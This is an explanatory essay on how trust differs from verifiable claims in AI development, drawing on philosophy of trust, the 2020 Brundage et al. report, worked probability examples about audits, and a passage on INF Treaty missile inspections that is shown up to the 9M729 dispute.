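# Trust and verifiable claims in AI development: how they differ and how one supports the other

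## What trust, trustworthiness and verifiable claims are

Trust means relying on another party when you stand to lose something if that party fails. People trust pilots, pharmacists, banks and governments, mostly without seeing how they work. A verifiable claim is a statement precise enough for evidence to count for or against it, such as a pharmacy's statement that its vaccine fridge stayed between two and eight degrees all month. A claim that survives checking can be a reason to trust whoever made it, but trust and verification can also exist separately. A person can trust a friend who has never offered evidence for anything, and can confirm every line of a stranger's tax return without trusting the stranger.

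People need trust largely because they can check so little. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, nearly all practical planning draws on more information than one person could gather and verify. The same difficulty arises with developers, the organisations that build or deploy AI systems. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that outsiders are often ill-equipped to judge whether a developer's conduct matches its stated principles. They can then take the developer's word, look for evidence, or decline to rely on the developer.

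### A trusts B to do X

Many accounts of trust fit the form "A trusts B to do X". A's trust can be an attitude, such as feeling sure that B will come, or an act, such as handing over the house keys. B is trustworthy if B deserves trust in some matter, whether or not anyone gives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence and willingness to do X as two clear conditions for trustworthiness. Philosophers disagree about whether B must also be willing for a certain kind of reason, such as care for A.

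Trust and trustworthiness belong to different parties, so either can occur without the other. For example, a driver may trust a trustworthy mechanic, who works carefully and bills only for what he has done. Her neighbour trusts an untrustworthy garage, which has twice charged him for brake pads it never fitted. A newcomer whom a garage elsewhere once cheated does not trust the careful mechanic, even though the mechanic is trustworthy. Drivers who have heard about the brake pads rightly distrust the garage that charged for them.

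Mismatches between trust and trustworthiness can be harmful. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill cites the investors, including professionals, who placed billions with the fraudster Bernard Madoff. She also cites parents in Britain and Germany who refused the MMR vaccine because they mistakenly believed it was riskier than measles.

Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a review of papers from two AI-ethics conferences, that some writers use "trustworthiness" to mean an objective attribute of the trusted party, while others mean the truster's perception of that party. If trustworthiness were only the truster's perception, trust could not be misplaced, and the neighbour with the missing brake pads could not have been wrong about his garage.

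People seldom spell out everything they expect, so the X in the formula can be incomplete. Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), prefers the form "A trusts B with valued thing C", where B has some discretion in looking after C. One of her examples is a child sent to post a letter. The task seems to need no judgement, but if the child finds the mailbox sealed, the parent trusts him to bring the letter home rather than leave it on the ledge. This discretion has limits. A babysitter who decides to repaint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, even if he meant well, because the parents trusted him only to care for the child.

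### Five accounts, and what each makes of evidence

In a 1988 definition reproduced in the *World Database of Trust*, the sociologist Diego Gambetta describes trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that another agent will perform some action. The trusting agent makes this estimate before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it ever can, and the action must affect what the trusting agent does. For Gambetta, calling another agent trustworthy means putting the probability high enough to consider cooperating with them. Wilson (2008), drawing on his years as head of the British civil service, applies the same idea to public officials in *Trust in Public Life*. He says people trust officials when they are willing to believe that officials behave properly "out of sight".

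On this view, any evidence that changes the probability is relevant, whether it concerns B's record, B's character or the penalty B would face for failing. Furlong, in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought*, calls the version that economists adopted purely calculative. But Gambetta himself remarks, in a passage quoted in Allegra Lab's *Trust*, that granting trust can produce the behaviour that seemed to be its precondition. A new employee may take more care with the till because the owner left her alone with it. The probability then depends partly on A's own decision, and earlier evidence can understate it.

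In 1995 Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, who study organisations, shifted the emphasis from the estimate to the willingness to act on it. They define trust as A's willingness to be vulnerable to B's actions, in the expectation that B will do something that matters to A, whether or not A can monitor or control B. They trace this willingness to A's general readiness to trust and to three qualities that A perceives in B. Ability is skill in the matter at hand, benevolence is B's wish to do A good apart from any profit in it, and integrity is adherence to principles that A finds acceptable. *Trust me, I'm a negotiator* similarly defines trust in bargaining as willingness to reveal information that the other side could use against the person revealing it.

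This division helps sort evidence, because a finding about one quality may have no bearing on another. A surgeon's complication rate is evidence of ability, but not of whether the surgeon recommends unnecessary operations. Likewise, a developer might show by careful testing that it can build a secure system without showing whether it would keep a promise that went against its interests.

The political scientist Russell Hardin argued that A trusts B when A believes that B has an interest in taking A's interests seriously, typically because B wants the relationship to continue. He called this "encapsulated interest" because B's interest contains A's. For example, a shopkeeper who depends on regular customers has more reason to sell fresh fish than one who serves passing tourists. On this account, A should look for evidence about B's incentives and how long they will last, since even a sincere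 promise adds little if the incentive behind it is about to disappear.

Trustworthiness may depend on more than incentives. James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, models the temptation to exploit trust as a product of an agent's incentives and personal characteristics, so two people in the same position can differ. Other people's behaviour also matters. *Trustworthy by Convention* (Bigoni, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment that had people deal with several trustees at once and made the decision to trust depend on beliefs about the prevailing convention. If most sellers in a market cheat, a buyer has reason to be wary even of a seller she knows nothing bad about.

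Baier argues that trust takes more than reliance. We can rely on people whenever we expect them to behave a certain way, even if only out of habit, fear or greed. To trust them is to rely on their good will. For example, after someone poisons food in a shop, customers with nowhere else to go may keep buying there, counting on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. These customers rely on other people's fear of the guards but no longer trust those people.

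Baier also distinguishes trust from mere reliance by what happens when each fails. Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but would have had no complaint against him. Those who trust, she writes, can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". Later philosophers often shortened this to the claim that every breach of trust is a betrayal. *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* corrects this reading by pointing to the phrase "let down". A friend who forgets to water the plants has let someone down, but "betrayal" would be too strong a word.

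On Baier's account, reasonable trust requires good grounds for confidence in the trusted person's good will, or at least no good grounds for expecting ill will or indifference. Evidence of good will is hard to get because of the discretion she puts at the centre of trust. A surgeon or plumber with wide discretion can pass off neglect as an honest error of judgement. The particular danger for the truster is harm not yet noticed, or disguised ill will. Baier also does not think trust is always worth protecting, since exploitation and conspiracy thrive on it as much as justice and fellowship do.

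O'Neill starts from the practical problem of whom to trust, and in what. Trust benefits those who give it only if they place it well, so more trust is not in itself a sensible aim. Surveys are little help in placing it. In a 2007 British poll she cites, 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. Those figures record attitudes to whole professions, which can be formed without evidence. A patient needs to know about one doctor, and often only whether one statement is true or one commitment reliable. For that, O'Neill looks to evidence of honesty, competence, reliability and motivation. People judge these well enough among neighbours and shopkeepers, but with distant institutions they usually have to rely on indirect signs such as guarantees, professional qualifications and audits, some of which she thinks serve the public badly.

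Her account makes the dispute between Baier and the others over what trust is less pressing for someone making a decision, though it does not settle the dispute. This is because each of them names something worth finding out about B: B's record, skills, incentives or good will.

### Verifiable claims

Brundage and colleagues gave the definition most often associated with AI development, in which a verifiable claim is a falsifiable statement that evidence and argument can make more or less likely to be true. "We take safety seriously" hardly qualifies, since almost any conduct is compatible with it. "An outside firm tested this system for two weeks before release" qualifies because contracts, access logs and the firm's staff could confirm or contradict it. Verification means gathering and weighing such evidence.

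Being verifiable is different from being true. A supermarket's claim that it sold no expired milk last year is verifiable even if its stock records prove it false. A shop assistant may truthfully say that he had a customer's welfare in mind when he recommended a pair of shoes, but nobody can now verify what he was thinking. Verifiability also depends on who has access to the evidence. The supermarket's accountant can check the claim about the milk, but a customer may not be able to.

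A disclosure is a release of information, and it may not contain a definite claim. A company can publish thousands of pages of technical records without stating what they are supposed to show. Even when there is a claim, the reader may be unable to use the material. O'Neill's example is the complex paperwork that doctors and medical researchers give patients to get informed consent, on the assumption that people can use difficult information to decide whether to trust. Such paperwork can be complete and accurate without helping patients make that decision.

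Formal verification is stricter than verification in the everyday sense. It requires a mathematical proof that a technical statement is true, given certain assumptions. Engineers might prove, for example, that a sorting program always returns its list in order, provided that the processor executes each instruction correctly. Nobody can prove in this way that a company deleted its customers' records in March. Investigators can examine the disks, look for backup copies and interview the staff, but even a well-supported conclusion could still be wrong.

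Each of these checks concerns the statement itself. Even a true statement may not be a good reason to rely on the party that made it. For example, two weeks of outside testing may have taken place as described but been far too short.

### When the evidence is enough to rely on someone

How probable B's performance has to be depends on what A stands to win and lose. Let G be A's gain if B performs, L the loss if B fails, and p the probability that B performs. Suppose also that A gets nothing, good or bad, by declining. Relying on B is then worth, on average,

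pG − (1 − p)L.

This is greater than zero, and A does better to rely than to decline, when

p > L / (G + L).

A shopper can buy a bicycle for £1,000 from an established shop, or pay £800 in advance to an unknown seller online. She saves £200 if the online seller delivers and loses £800 if the seller vanishes. Here G = £200 and L = £800, so the threshold for the probability of delivery is 800/1,000, or 0.8. On average, she gains £100 by buying online if the probability is 0.9 and loses £100 if it is 0.7. A larger potential loss moves the threshold closer to 1. With the same gain and a loss of £9,800, she would need a probability above 0.98.

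A verified claim can raise p only if it separates good sellers from bad ones. Suppose the shopper starts with p at 0.6. The seller claims to have traded from the same address for five years, and a public register confirms it. If 95% of the sellers who would deliver could pass this check, but only 20% of those who would not, p rises to about 0.88 and she should buy. If 70% of the sellers who would not deliver could also pass, p rises only to about 0.67 and she should not buy, even though the claim is just as true. O'Neill notes that untrustworthy people have to mask what they are, so they will look for signs that are easy to copy. Michael Bacharach and Gambetta address this problem in a chapter of *Trust in Society*, where they ask how well people can detect trustworthiness in others.

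Other arrangements work without changing anyone's opinion of the seller. If the shopper's bank would refund £500 of a failed purchase, her loss would fall to £300 and the threshold to 0.6. Monitoring is another option, and James builds his model around the choice between monitoring and trusting. Suppose instead that the shopper could pay £100 to supervise the order closely enough to make delivery certain. She would then keep £100 of her saving whatever the seller was like, and would do better to rely on the seller unsupervised only if the probability of delivery were above 0.9. Monitoring this complete replaces trust. According to the 2008 edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a truster who could guarantee the outcome would have no need to trust.

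The calculation assumes that the shopper knows p, but she rarely does. Krueger, Grüning and Aizenberg argue that trusting another person is a decision under uncertainty rather than risk, because people can only roughly estimate the probability that the other will reciprocate. Someone who estimates p at between 0.7 and 0.9 can't tell whether it exceeds a threshold of 0.8.

On Baier's account, the rule has a more basic limit that better estimates would not remove, because it is a rule for reliance rather than trust. It gives a probability of 0.9 the same weight whether that probability comes from fear of the police or from good will. Hinchman argues in *Disappointed Yet Unbetrayed* that if B does what A trusted him to do only because somebody forced him, A gets the promised result, but B may still have betrayed A's trust. The rule would record only a gain of G in this case.

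The same holds for people who have little choice. Suppose the customers of the poisoned shop have no other source of food, so declining to buy also harms them. With G = 2, L = 8 and a loss of 5 from going without, relying becomes the better option at any probability above 0.3. People in that position may go on relying on a party they have every reason to distrust, so their continued custom is poor evidence that they trust it, and even poorer evidence that they should. They can decide to buy the food, but Baier argues that an adult cannot simply decide to trust on being told "Trust me!"

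Her stress on discretion also raises a difficulty about p and L. The shopper will know whether the bicycle arrived, but a patient may never learn whether a surgeon chose the better operation or the more convenient one, and the surgeon is often the one who explains the result. If B can cause a loss and conceal it, A may have counted unnoticed failures as successes, which would make an estimate of p based on A's record too high.

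## A 2020 report that moved from trust to verifiable claims

Brundage and colleagues' project began in earnest at a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, AI companies and civil society discussed trust in AI development. The organisers had invited experts in several aspects of trust, including outside auditing and secure computer hardware. By the time the report came out a year later, with 59 authors, its subject had narrowed to verifiable claims.

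An appendix explains the change. The lead authors recruited more people after the workshop, but the group still lacked expertise in some aspects of trust. Partly in response to outside reviewers, they gradually narrowed the scope to avoid overreach and "stay in our lane". The move to claims therefore reflects the group's expertise, and they never argued that claims are the most important part of trust. They also acknowledge that the workshop had too few women and people of colour, and would have benefited from more people from low-income communities and more people with disabilities. Nobody peer-reviewed the report as a whole, and some of the listed authors may disagree with parts of it.

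Brundage and colleagues had two reasons for thinking that claims mattered. First, more than 80 organisations had published ethical principles for AI, but the principles were not binding, and critics accused some developers of "ethics washing". The report compares this with air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than its publicity about safety. Even those safeguards sometimes fail. Second, a developer that cannot tell whether competing developers are being careful may cut corners to keep up with them. An appendix on arms control applies similar reasoning to states.

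Most of the report describes ten ways to produce evidence or help outsiders use it. Four concern institutions: outside audits (which Brundage returned to in a 2026 proposal), red teams that attack a system to find its weaknesses, payments to outsiders who report bias or safety flaws, and sharing information about accidents. Three concern software: records of how a developer built and ran a system, research into why systems produce their outputs, and methods of training on personal data without exposing it. The other three concern hardware: chips with security features, precise accounts of the computing power a project used, and public funding for academics' computing. With enough computing power, academics could repeat a company's experiment instead of trusting its reported result.

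### Trust as confidence in claims

In the 2020 report, A trusts B when evidence about the accuracy of B's claims, or related ones, gives A confidence that B's claims are reliable. B earns trust by providing evidence for its claims, and being trustworthy means "routinely providing sufficient evidence for claims made". This narrow sense of trust can be called claim-oriented trust.

Brundage and colleagues hope to help users answer questions such as how well a translation system protects sensitive documents. Suppose a translation company claims that it deletes its customers' documents within thirty days, and an auditor examines its servers and confirms this. If a law firm reads the audit and becomes more confident in the claim, the firm now trusts the company in the narrow sense, and the company has earned that trust. If the company generally offers evidence this good for its claims, it is also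 trustworthy in the narrow sense.

In this sense of trust, the X in "A trusts B to do X" is always "make accurate claims". A does not have to depend on B or risk anything, so a journalist who never sends the company a document can trust it as much as the law firm does. This trust also comes only from evidence, which excludes the trust people place in a friend who has never offered evidence for anything.

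Brundage and colleagues say they do not mean to add to the theory of trust, but they connect their usage to two existing accounts. Gambetta's fits more easily, because evidence about a developer's claims can help someone estimate how the developer will behave. To match the three qualities that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman listed, they suggest that a developer might signal benevolence by adopting ethical principles, that ability consists of the skills and resources to follow those principles, and that integrity requires enough transparency and incentive to make the developer follow them. This makes benevolence and integrity easier to observe but changes their meaning, because a developer with no principles might behave well while outsiders were watching and penalties were high.

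The report calls for well-calibrated trust, meaning confidence in "claims or actors" that is in proportion to the evidence. It warns that if people cannot check claims about AI, some will trust it blindly and others will reject it blindly, so it will be overused in some places and underused in others. Including actors goes beyond the definition of trust as a verb, which covers only claims. A few confirmed claims may or may not be enough to support confidence in an actor.

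### Six claims, from most to least checkable

In the report, Brundage and colleagues give six examples of claims that a developer might make, but they do not rank them. The table orders the claims roughly by how definite the standard is and how easily an outsider could get evidence.

| The developer's claim | What would show it to be false | Main difficulty in checking it |
|---|---|---|
| It will work with qualified outsiders to assess the risks and benefits of publishing its systems | A published system that no outsider assessed | Deciding who is qualified |
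| It will follow its own stated rules on using data | A use of data that the rules forbid | Ruling out uses that nobody recorded |
| The cloud services that run its systems are secure | A successful break-in | Tests can find weaknesses but cannot show that none remain |
| It will assess and report any harm its systems do to society | A harm that it failed to assess or report | Finding harms that nobody has studied and tracing them to one system |
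| It will not make or sell systems intended to cause harm | A contract or design document stating a harmful purpose | Establishing intentions that nobody wrote down |
| It will broadly act in society's interests | Hardly anything, because people disagree about what those interests are | Agreeing on what would count as evidence |

The first two could reasonably swap places. A developer that publishes four systems a year only has to prove that four outside assessments took place, and the assessors can confirm that they took part. The rules on data may be more precise, but the developer could break them at any time, so an investigator needs records that cover the whole period.

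Claims lower in the table are harder to check but often closer to what people want to know. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that narrow properties of a system are easier to verify than the general ones that tend to matter more to society. For example, it is easy to establish whether a system scored 97% on a particular safety test, but not whether it is safe.

Five of the six claims are also promises. Nobody can verify today that a developer will follow its data rules next year. An auditor can establish that the developer has followed them so far, and perhaps that breaking them would be difficult or expensive. Any conclusion about next year is an inference, and it is only as good as the reasons for thinking the developer's circumstances and aims will stay the same.

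### Claims, arguments and evidence

Breaking a vague claim into parts can make it more useful. To do this, Brundage and colleagues draw on a method called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which engineers use in the aviation, nuclear and defence industries. A claim is a statement put forward for others to accept, usually about some property of a system. Evidence is the basis for accepting it, such as test results, design documents or a record of past use. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. A subclaim is a claim that supports a larger one, and an assumption is a claim asserted without justification.

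Engineers put these together in an assurance case, a documented argument for some overall claim, such as that a nuclear power station is safe. In many industries, a regulator must find the case convincing before granting a certificate. Writing everything down lets people who did not help build the system challenge particular steps.

The report's example of a claim that would need many kinds of evidence is that a developer built a system in accordance with its ethical principles and the relevant laws. Suppose the translation company says this about its system. Its principles commit it to privacy and to fair treatment of people who speak different languages, and the law requires it to have permission for the documents it trains on. The claim then has at least three subclaims:

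- The company trained the system only on documents it had permission to use. The evidence is a register of training documents with a licence for each. The argument is that if the register is complete and every licence is valid, the company had permission for everything.
- The company deletes customers' documents within thirty days. The evidence is that an auditor, posing as a customer, uploaded specially marked documents and could not find them on the servers or backups a month later. The argument is that the company could not tell these documents from others, so it must have treated them all alike.
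- The system translates Somali about as accurately as French. The evidence is that professional translators scored 500 translated documents in each language. The argument is that these documents are similar enough to customers' documents for the scores to apply to them too.

In all three cases, the evidence can be sound and the argument can still fail. A contractor may have added documents to the training data without entering them in the register. The auditor may have searched every server the company disclosed, while copies remained on one it didn't disclose. The Somali test documents may have been news articles, although most customers send handwritten letters. Unless someone checks that the register and the list of servers are complete, the law firm is assuming that they are. The firm must still take some things on trust after a claim has passed a check, and this can be called residual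 trust. Setting out the argument shows the firm which assumptions it is still relying on, though it does not remove the need to trust them.

Even if the three subclaims are true, the original claim may not be. For example, fairness between speakers of different languages might require similar prices as well as similar accuracy. Someone has to decide which subclaims the principles imply, and the company has an interest in choosing ones it can satisfy.

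Evidence also goes out of date. The company could move to new servers the day after the audit. Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026), in *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, argue that occasional audits cannot keep up with AI systems that change quickly and act on their own. They propose software that repeatedly tests the evidence for each claim, records whether it passes, and combines the results into an overall status for the system and then for the organisation. They demonstrated the method on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, using the Australian government's guidelines for AI. Repeated testing would catch the server move sooner. But the results are hard to interpret without knowing how often a false claim would pass, and that rate can determine whether a pass is good enough.

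### What a checked claim implies about an unchecked one

The illustration that follows is not from Brundage and colleagues, and its numbers are hypothetical. Suppose the law firm puts the probability that the company deletes documents on time at 0.6. The auditor's check passes every true claim and catches three false claims in four, so a false claim has a 0.25 chance of passing. If the company's claim passes, the probability that it is true becomes

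(0.6 × 1) / (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.6 / 0.7 ≈ 0.86.

Out of 100 such claims, 60 would be true and would all pass the check. Of the 40 false claims, 10 would also pass, so 60 of the 70 claims that passed would be true. Suppose the firm's possible gain and loss mean that it should rely on a claim only if the probability that it is true is above 0.8, as for the shopper buying a bicycle. Then the firm was right to withhold its documents before the check and can send them now. If 60 in 100 claims are true to begin with, a check must catch more than five in eight false claims to raise that probability above 0.8.

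The calculation covers only the claim the auditor checked. The law firm probably depends on many other claims, and few customers could pay to have them all checked. The 2020 report's definition of trust allows evidence about "related" claims, so a check on one claim can support confidence in another. The strength of that support depends heavily on who chose the claims to be checked.

Suppose that the company has made 1,000 claims about its system. Before seeing any evidence, the firm considers every possible number of true claims, from 0 to 1,000, equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. An auditor then draws 20 of the claims at random and establishes beyond doubt that all 20 are true. The probability that the next claim drawn at random is also true is

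(20 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 21/22 ≈ 0.95.

The firm can learn so much from the 20 results because a company that often made false claims would be very unlikely to produce them. If only half its claims were true, the chance of drawing 20 true ones in a row would be less than one in a million. In general, after n random claims have all been true, the probability that the next one is true is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Passing a threshold of 0.8 would therefore take four true claims, and passing 0.98 would take 49.

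Now suppose that the company chooses the 20 claims itself and knows which of its claims are true. If it has at least 20 true claims, it will choose 20 of those. The audit therefore shows only that the company has at least 20 true claims. Among the other 980, every number of true claims from 0 to 980 is still equally likely, and the probability that any one of them is true is 0.5, as it was before the audit. The company could still announce that an independent auditor had confirmed 20 claims out of 20, just as it could after the random draw. A customer who did not ask how the claims were chosen could not tell the two audits apart.

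Random selection has limits too. The auditor can draw only from checkable claims that the company has made, so the 0.95 figure doesn't cover subjects the company hasn't addressed or promises nobody can check, such as a promise to act in society's interests. The calculation also gives every claim the same weight, so a company could do well with 950 true statements about file formats and 50 false ones about security.

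A customer can allow for some of this by asking why one claim should bear on another. If the same engineers handle deletion and backups, evidence that they do one properly is some evidence that they do the other properly too. It is weaker evidence that Somali translations are accurate, because that depends on different people and skills. A company also has more reason to lie about some things than others, so one that was honest when the truth was flattering may not be honest when the truth would drive customers away.

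### What the narrow sense leaves out

Brundage and colleagues write that making verifiable claims is only part of trustworthy AI development. They mention four other parts: the developer's values, how far it involves affected communities in its decisions, what recourse it gives outsiders affected by its actions, and whether relevant laws exist and are enforced.

Suppose an immigration authority uses the translation company's system to interview asylum seekers. The company's values affect whether it takes the contract and what conditions it sets. If the company consults Somali speakers before testing the system, it may learn which mistakes are most likely to ruin an applicant's case. It could offer recourse by having a human interpreter redo any translation an applicant disputes. A law might guarantee an interpreter, which would protect applicants even if the company were untrustworthy.

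Most of these things could arguably be stated as verifiable claims too. The company might claim that it consulted 40 Somali speakers, or that a human interpreter reviews every disputed translation within five days, and an auditor could confirm both. But the audit would not show whether the company changed anything after the consultation, unless it had claimed to, or whether five days is soon enough for someone who faces removal in three. Answering those questions takes a judgement about what the company ought to do as well as evidence of its conduct.

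The objection also assumes the developer will make the claims. Since the narrow sense covers only "claims made", a developer can satisfy it by claiming very little. The 20 chosen claims had the same problem, except that here the developer chooses what to claim in the first place. The report's remedy is to let others influence that choice. Better ways of checking would let users, campaigners and governments make more specific demands. Brundage and colleagues also say regulation will be needed to make developers provide evidence on the important claims they make.

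Even a claim that outsiders can check may have little effect. Customers may choose a product partly for convenience or brand loyalty and not ask for the evidence. And if someone shows that a claim is false, the people harmed may lack the power to change anything. A law firm that finds its translation company has not deleted its documents can switch to another company, but an asylum seeker cannot choose which system the immigration authority uses.

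A developer can be trustworthy in the narrow sense but not in the ordinary one. Suppose a developer sells face recognition to a police force that uses it to identify peaceful protesters. It publishes the contract, the purpose and the error rates, and gives full access to auditors, who confirm everything it says, so it is trustworthy in the narrow sense. Protesters could reasonably believe its statements about what the cameras can do, and might use them to avoid being identified, but they would have no reason to trust it with their safety. Brundage and colleagues can accept this result because they treat a developer's values as a separate part of trustworthiness, but a reader who saw only the word "trustworthy" could be badly misled.

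The second developer is a small company that has always handled its customers' data carefully, but it kept no detailed records until last month and cannot afford an audit. It deserves its customers' trust, but in the narrow sense it is not trustworthy. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that many careful companies have a similar problem. Buyers who cannot tell good systems from bad ones with the same marketing will discount every company's claims equally, so careful companies are not rewarded for their care. Publishing more information can even put a careful company at a disadvantage, because it reveals weaknesses to competitors and people who might sue, a risk that a company avoids by publishing nothing. The paper cites a 2026 survey of 56 people working in venture capital, in which 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices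 were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

A customer may reasonably avoid the second developer even though it is trustworthy, just as the newcomer does not trust the careful mechanic. She would have better grounds for suspicion if the company could easily provide evidence but refused, since a company with nothing to hide usually has less reason to refuse.

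### Definitions that make verifiability part of trustworthiness

Some later definitions would also exclude the second developer. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". The vocabulary covers systems and their associated services, although its introduction also mentions a need to communicate the trustworthiness of the organisations that provide them.

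This definition is broader than the narrow sense in the 2020 report, because a system has to meet expectations as well as come with evidence. Whether the face-recognition system qualifies depends on whose expectations count, since it may do everything the police expect without doing anything the protesters would want. The careful company's service meets its customers' expectations, but it fails the definition if nobody can verify that. It might pass if an auditor with enough time and access could establish the facts, because a claim can be verifiable even if nobody has checked it.

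Lupo and colleagues use a stricter definition. Citing an ISO/IEC document from 2022, they describe trustworthiness in AI governance as "a validated and verified claim of responsible use of AI technology", so somebody must have done the checking. This also makes trustworthiness a kind of claim, whereas in the ISO/IEC vocabulary it is an ability. On this wording, a system could become trustworthy when an auditor finished checking it, even if neither the system nor the people who run it had changed. They add that their framework describes how organisations demonstrate trustworthiness and leaves open what trustworthiness is. Demonstrating trustworthiness is a more plausible description of what an audit does.

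Papakonstantinou and colleagues emphasize results. They use "responsible AI" for the processes inside a company and "trustworthy AI" for systems whose effects are safe, reliable, fair and beneficial, and can be independently verified as such by outsiders. The face-recognition system isn't trustworthy by this definition because of what it does to protesters, however good its documentation. The careful company's system isn't either, until someone can verify its effects. They want independent certificates that buyers could use to compare systems, and the verification requirement makes sense for that purpose because a certifier can't certify good conduct that it has no means of confirming.

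Separating trustworthiness from verifiability is more useful for deciding whom to trust. If trustworthiness includes being verifiable, a careful company and a careless one that both lack records would both be called untrustworthy, even though the first needs to keep better records and the second needs to change how it works.

Twelve of the 2020 report's authors distinguish being trustworthy from providing evidence of it in a shorter follow-up in *Science*, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021). They describe arrangements in which developers "can earn trust - if they are trustworthy", a condition that would make little sense if being trustworthy simply meant providing evidence. They also write that developers must follow good practices and be seen to follow them. The careful company meets the first requirement but not the second.

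The article keeps seven of the report's ten recommended mechanisms and drops the three on hardware. It also says more about what the mechanisms leave out. The authors write that trust in a technical object depends mainly on its competence and reliability, but that trust in people and institutions also depends on motives and integrity, and their mechanisms mostly do not address motives. They want developers to show that they are trustworthy in other ways, through healthy and fair workplaces, protection for whistle-blowers, and attention to wider social and environmental responsibilities. Protecting whistle-blowers could also improve the evidence, since an employee may know about a server that an auditor was not shown.

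Avin and colleagues attach two conditions to outside audits. People must be able to trust the auditors, and a developer that fails an audit must face real consequences. If the law firm can't trust the auditor, whom the translation company may be paying, the audit won't settle its doubts about the company. And if failing has no consequences, the company could fail the audit and still keep the documents.

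## Missile inspections under the 1987 INF Treaty

In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspect each other, which avoided the need for a trusted outside auditor. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed that December, banned their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*, each side had three years from 1 June 1988, when the treaty took effect, to destroy these missiles and their launchers and support equipment.

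At the signing, Reagan quoted a Russian proverb, "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev remarked that Reagan said it at every meeting. The proverb's meaning is not obvious, since someone who fully trusted the other side would seem to have no need to verify.

The United States had long demanded on-site inspections, and Soviet leaders before Gorbachev had resisted them as a cover for spying. According to a treaty history hosted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021), by July 1987 the Soviet Union had agreed in principle to exchange data, let observers watch the destruction of missiles and admit inspectors. The United States then dropped its proposal for inspections anywhere at any time, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own sensitive facilities.

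### How the inspections worked

Verification began with each side's claims about itself. In a memorandum attached to the treaty, both sides listed their missiles and launchers and where they kept them. These claims were specific enough for an inspector to check by going to a named base and counting the launchers. Each side could also compare the other's list with its own satellite images.

Inspectors then visited the listed sites to check the lists, in what the treaty called baseline inspections. The US government had set up an On-Site Inspection Agency for this work. According to the agency's official history, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, American teams carried out 114 inspections in the 60 days from 1 July 1988. These covered 129 sites in the Soviet Union, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, 79 of them missile bases. Soviet teams carried out 31 inspections at American sites,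 and together the two sides recorded 7,681 items. The agency's chronology, in the same archive, gives 133 American baseline inspections instead of 114.

Next, each side destroyed its missiles while the other's inspectors watched. Crews burned or blew up ballistic missiles, launched some of them, and cut cruise missiles in half. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* gives totals of 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles, which add up to the 2,692 that the U.S. State Department published in 2001. In May 1991, the Soviet Union destroyed the last of its 654 SS-20s, the missiles that had most worried western Europe. The cover of Harahan's official history, *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, shows the American and Soviet team chiefs signing the report together, which made it hard for either government to dispute the result later.

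Destroying old missiles would have achieved little if factories were making new ones, so each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's plants, day and night. According to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA), the Americans watched a plant at Votkinsk that had made SS-20s, and the Soviets watched one at Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Votkinsk still assembled the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. Its first stage resembled the SS-20's, so inspectors there checked vehicles large enough to carry an SS-20 and could X-ray missile canisters to see which type was inside.

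Short-notice inspections made it risky to bring missiles back to a site after the inspectors had left. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, each side could carry out up to 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. This allowed each side up to 185 inspections in total, but only at sites designated under the treaty.

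Suppose one side hid a missile at one of 100 designated sites and never moved it, and the other inspected 20 of those sites at random each year. The inspectors' chance of finding the missile would be 20% in the first year and 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, over three years. If the missile were at a site outside the list, they would have no chance of finding it, because inspections were restricted to listed sites.

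When the two sides disagreed about procedure, they took the matter to a joint body, the Special Verification Commission. According to the U.S. State Department, the commission met 26 times in 13 years, and the parties made 16 amendments to their detailed inspection rules. By one count from the 1990s, American teams had by then carried out almost 500 inspections, and Soviet and Russian teams nearly 300.

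The inspections ended at midnight on 31 May 2001, as the original treaty specified, but the ban had no end date. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the parties were still forbidden to produce, possess or flight-test the missiles. Russia and the United States still claimed to have no such missiles, but neither could send inspectors to check.

### The dispute over the 9M729

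In July 2014 the US government publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile with a banned range. It had raised the matter privately the year before. Russia denied breaking the treaty and said the Americans had not specified which missile they meant. In late 2017 an American official publicly identified it as the 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was within the limit.

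Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, gave a fuller account of the accusation in November 2018. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher on land if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. According to Coats, Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Either test could look permissible by itself, but together they would show that Russia had a mobile, ground-launched missile able to fly a banned distance.

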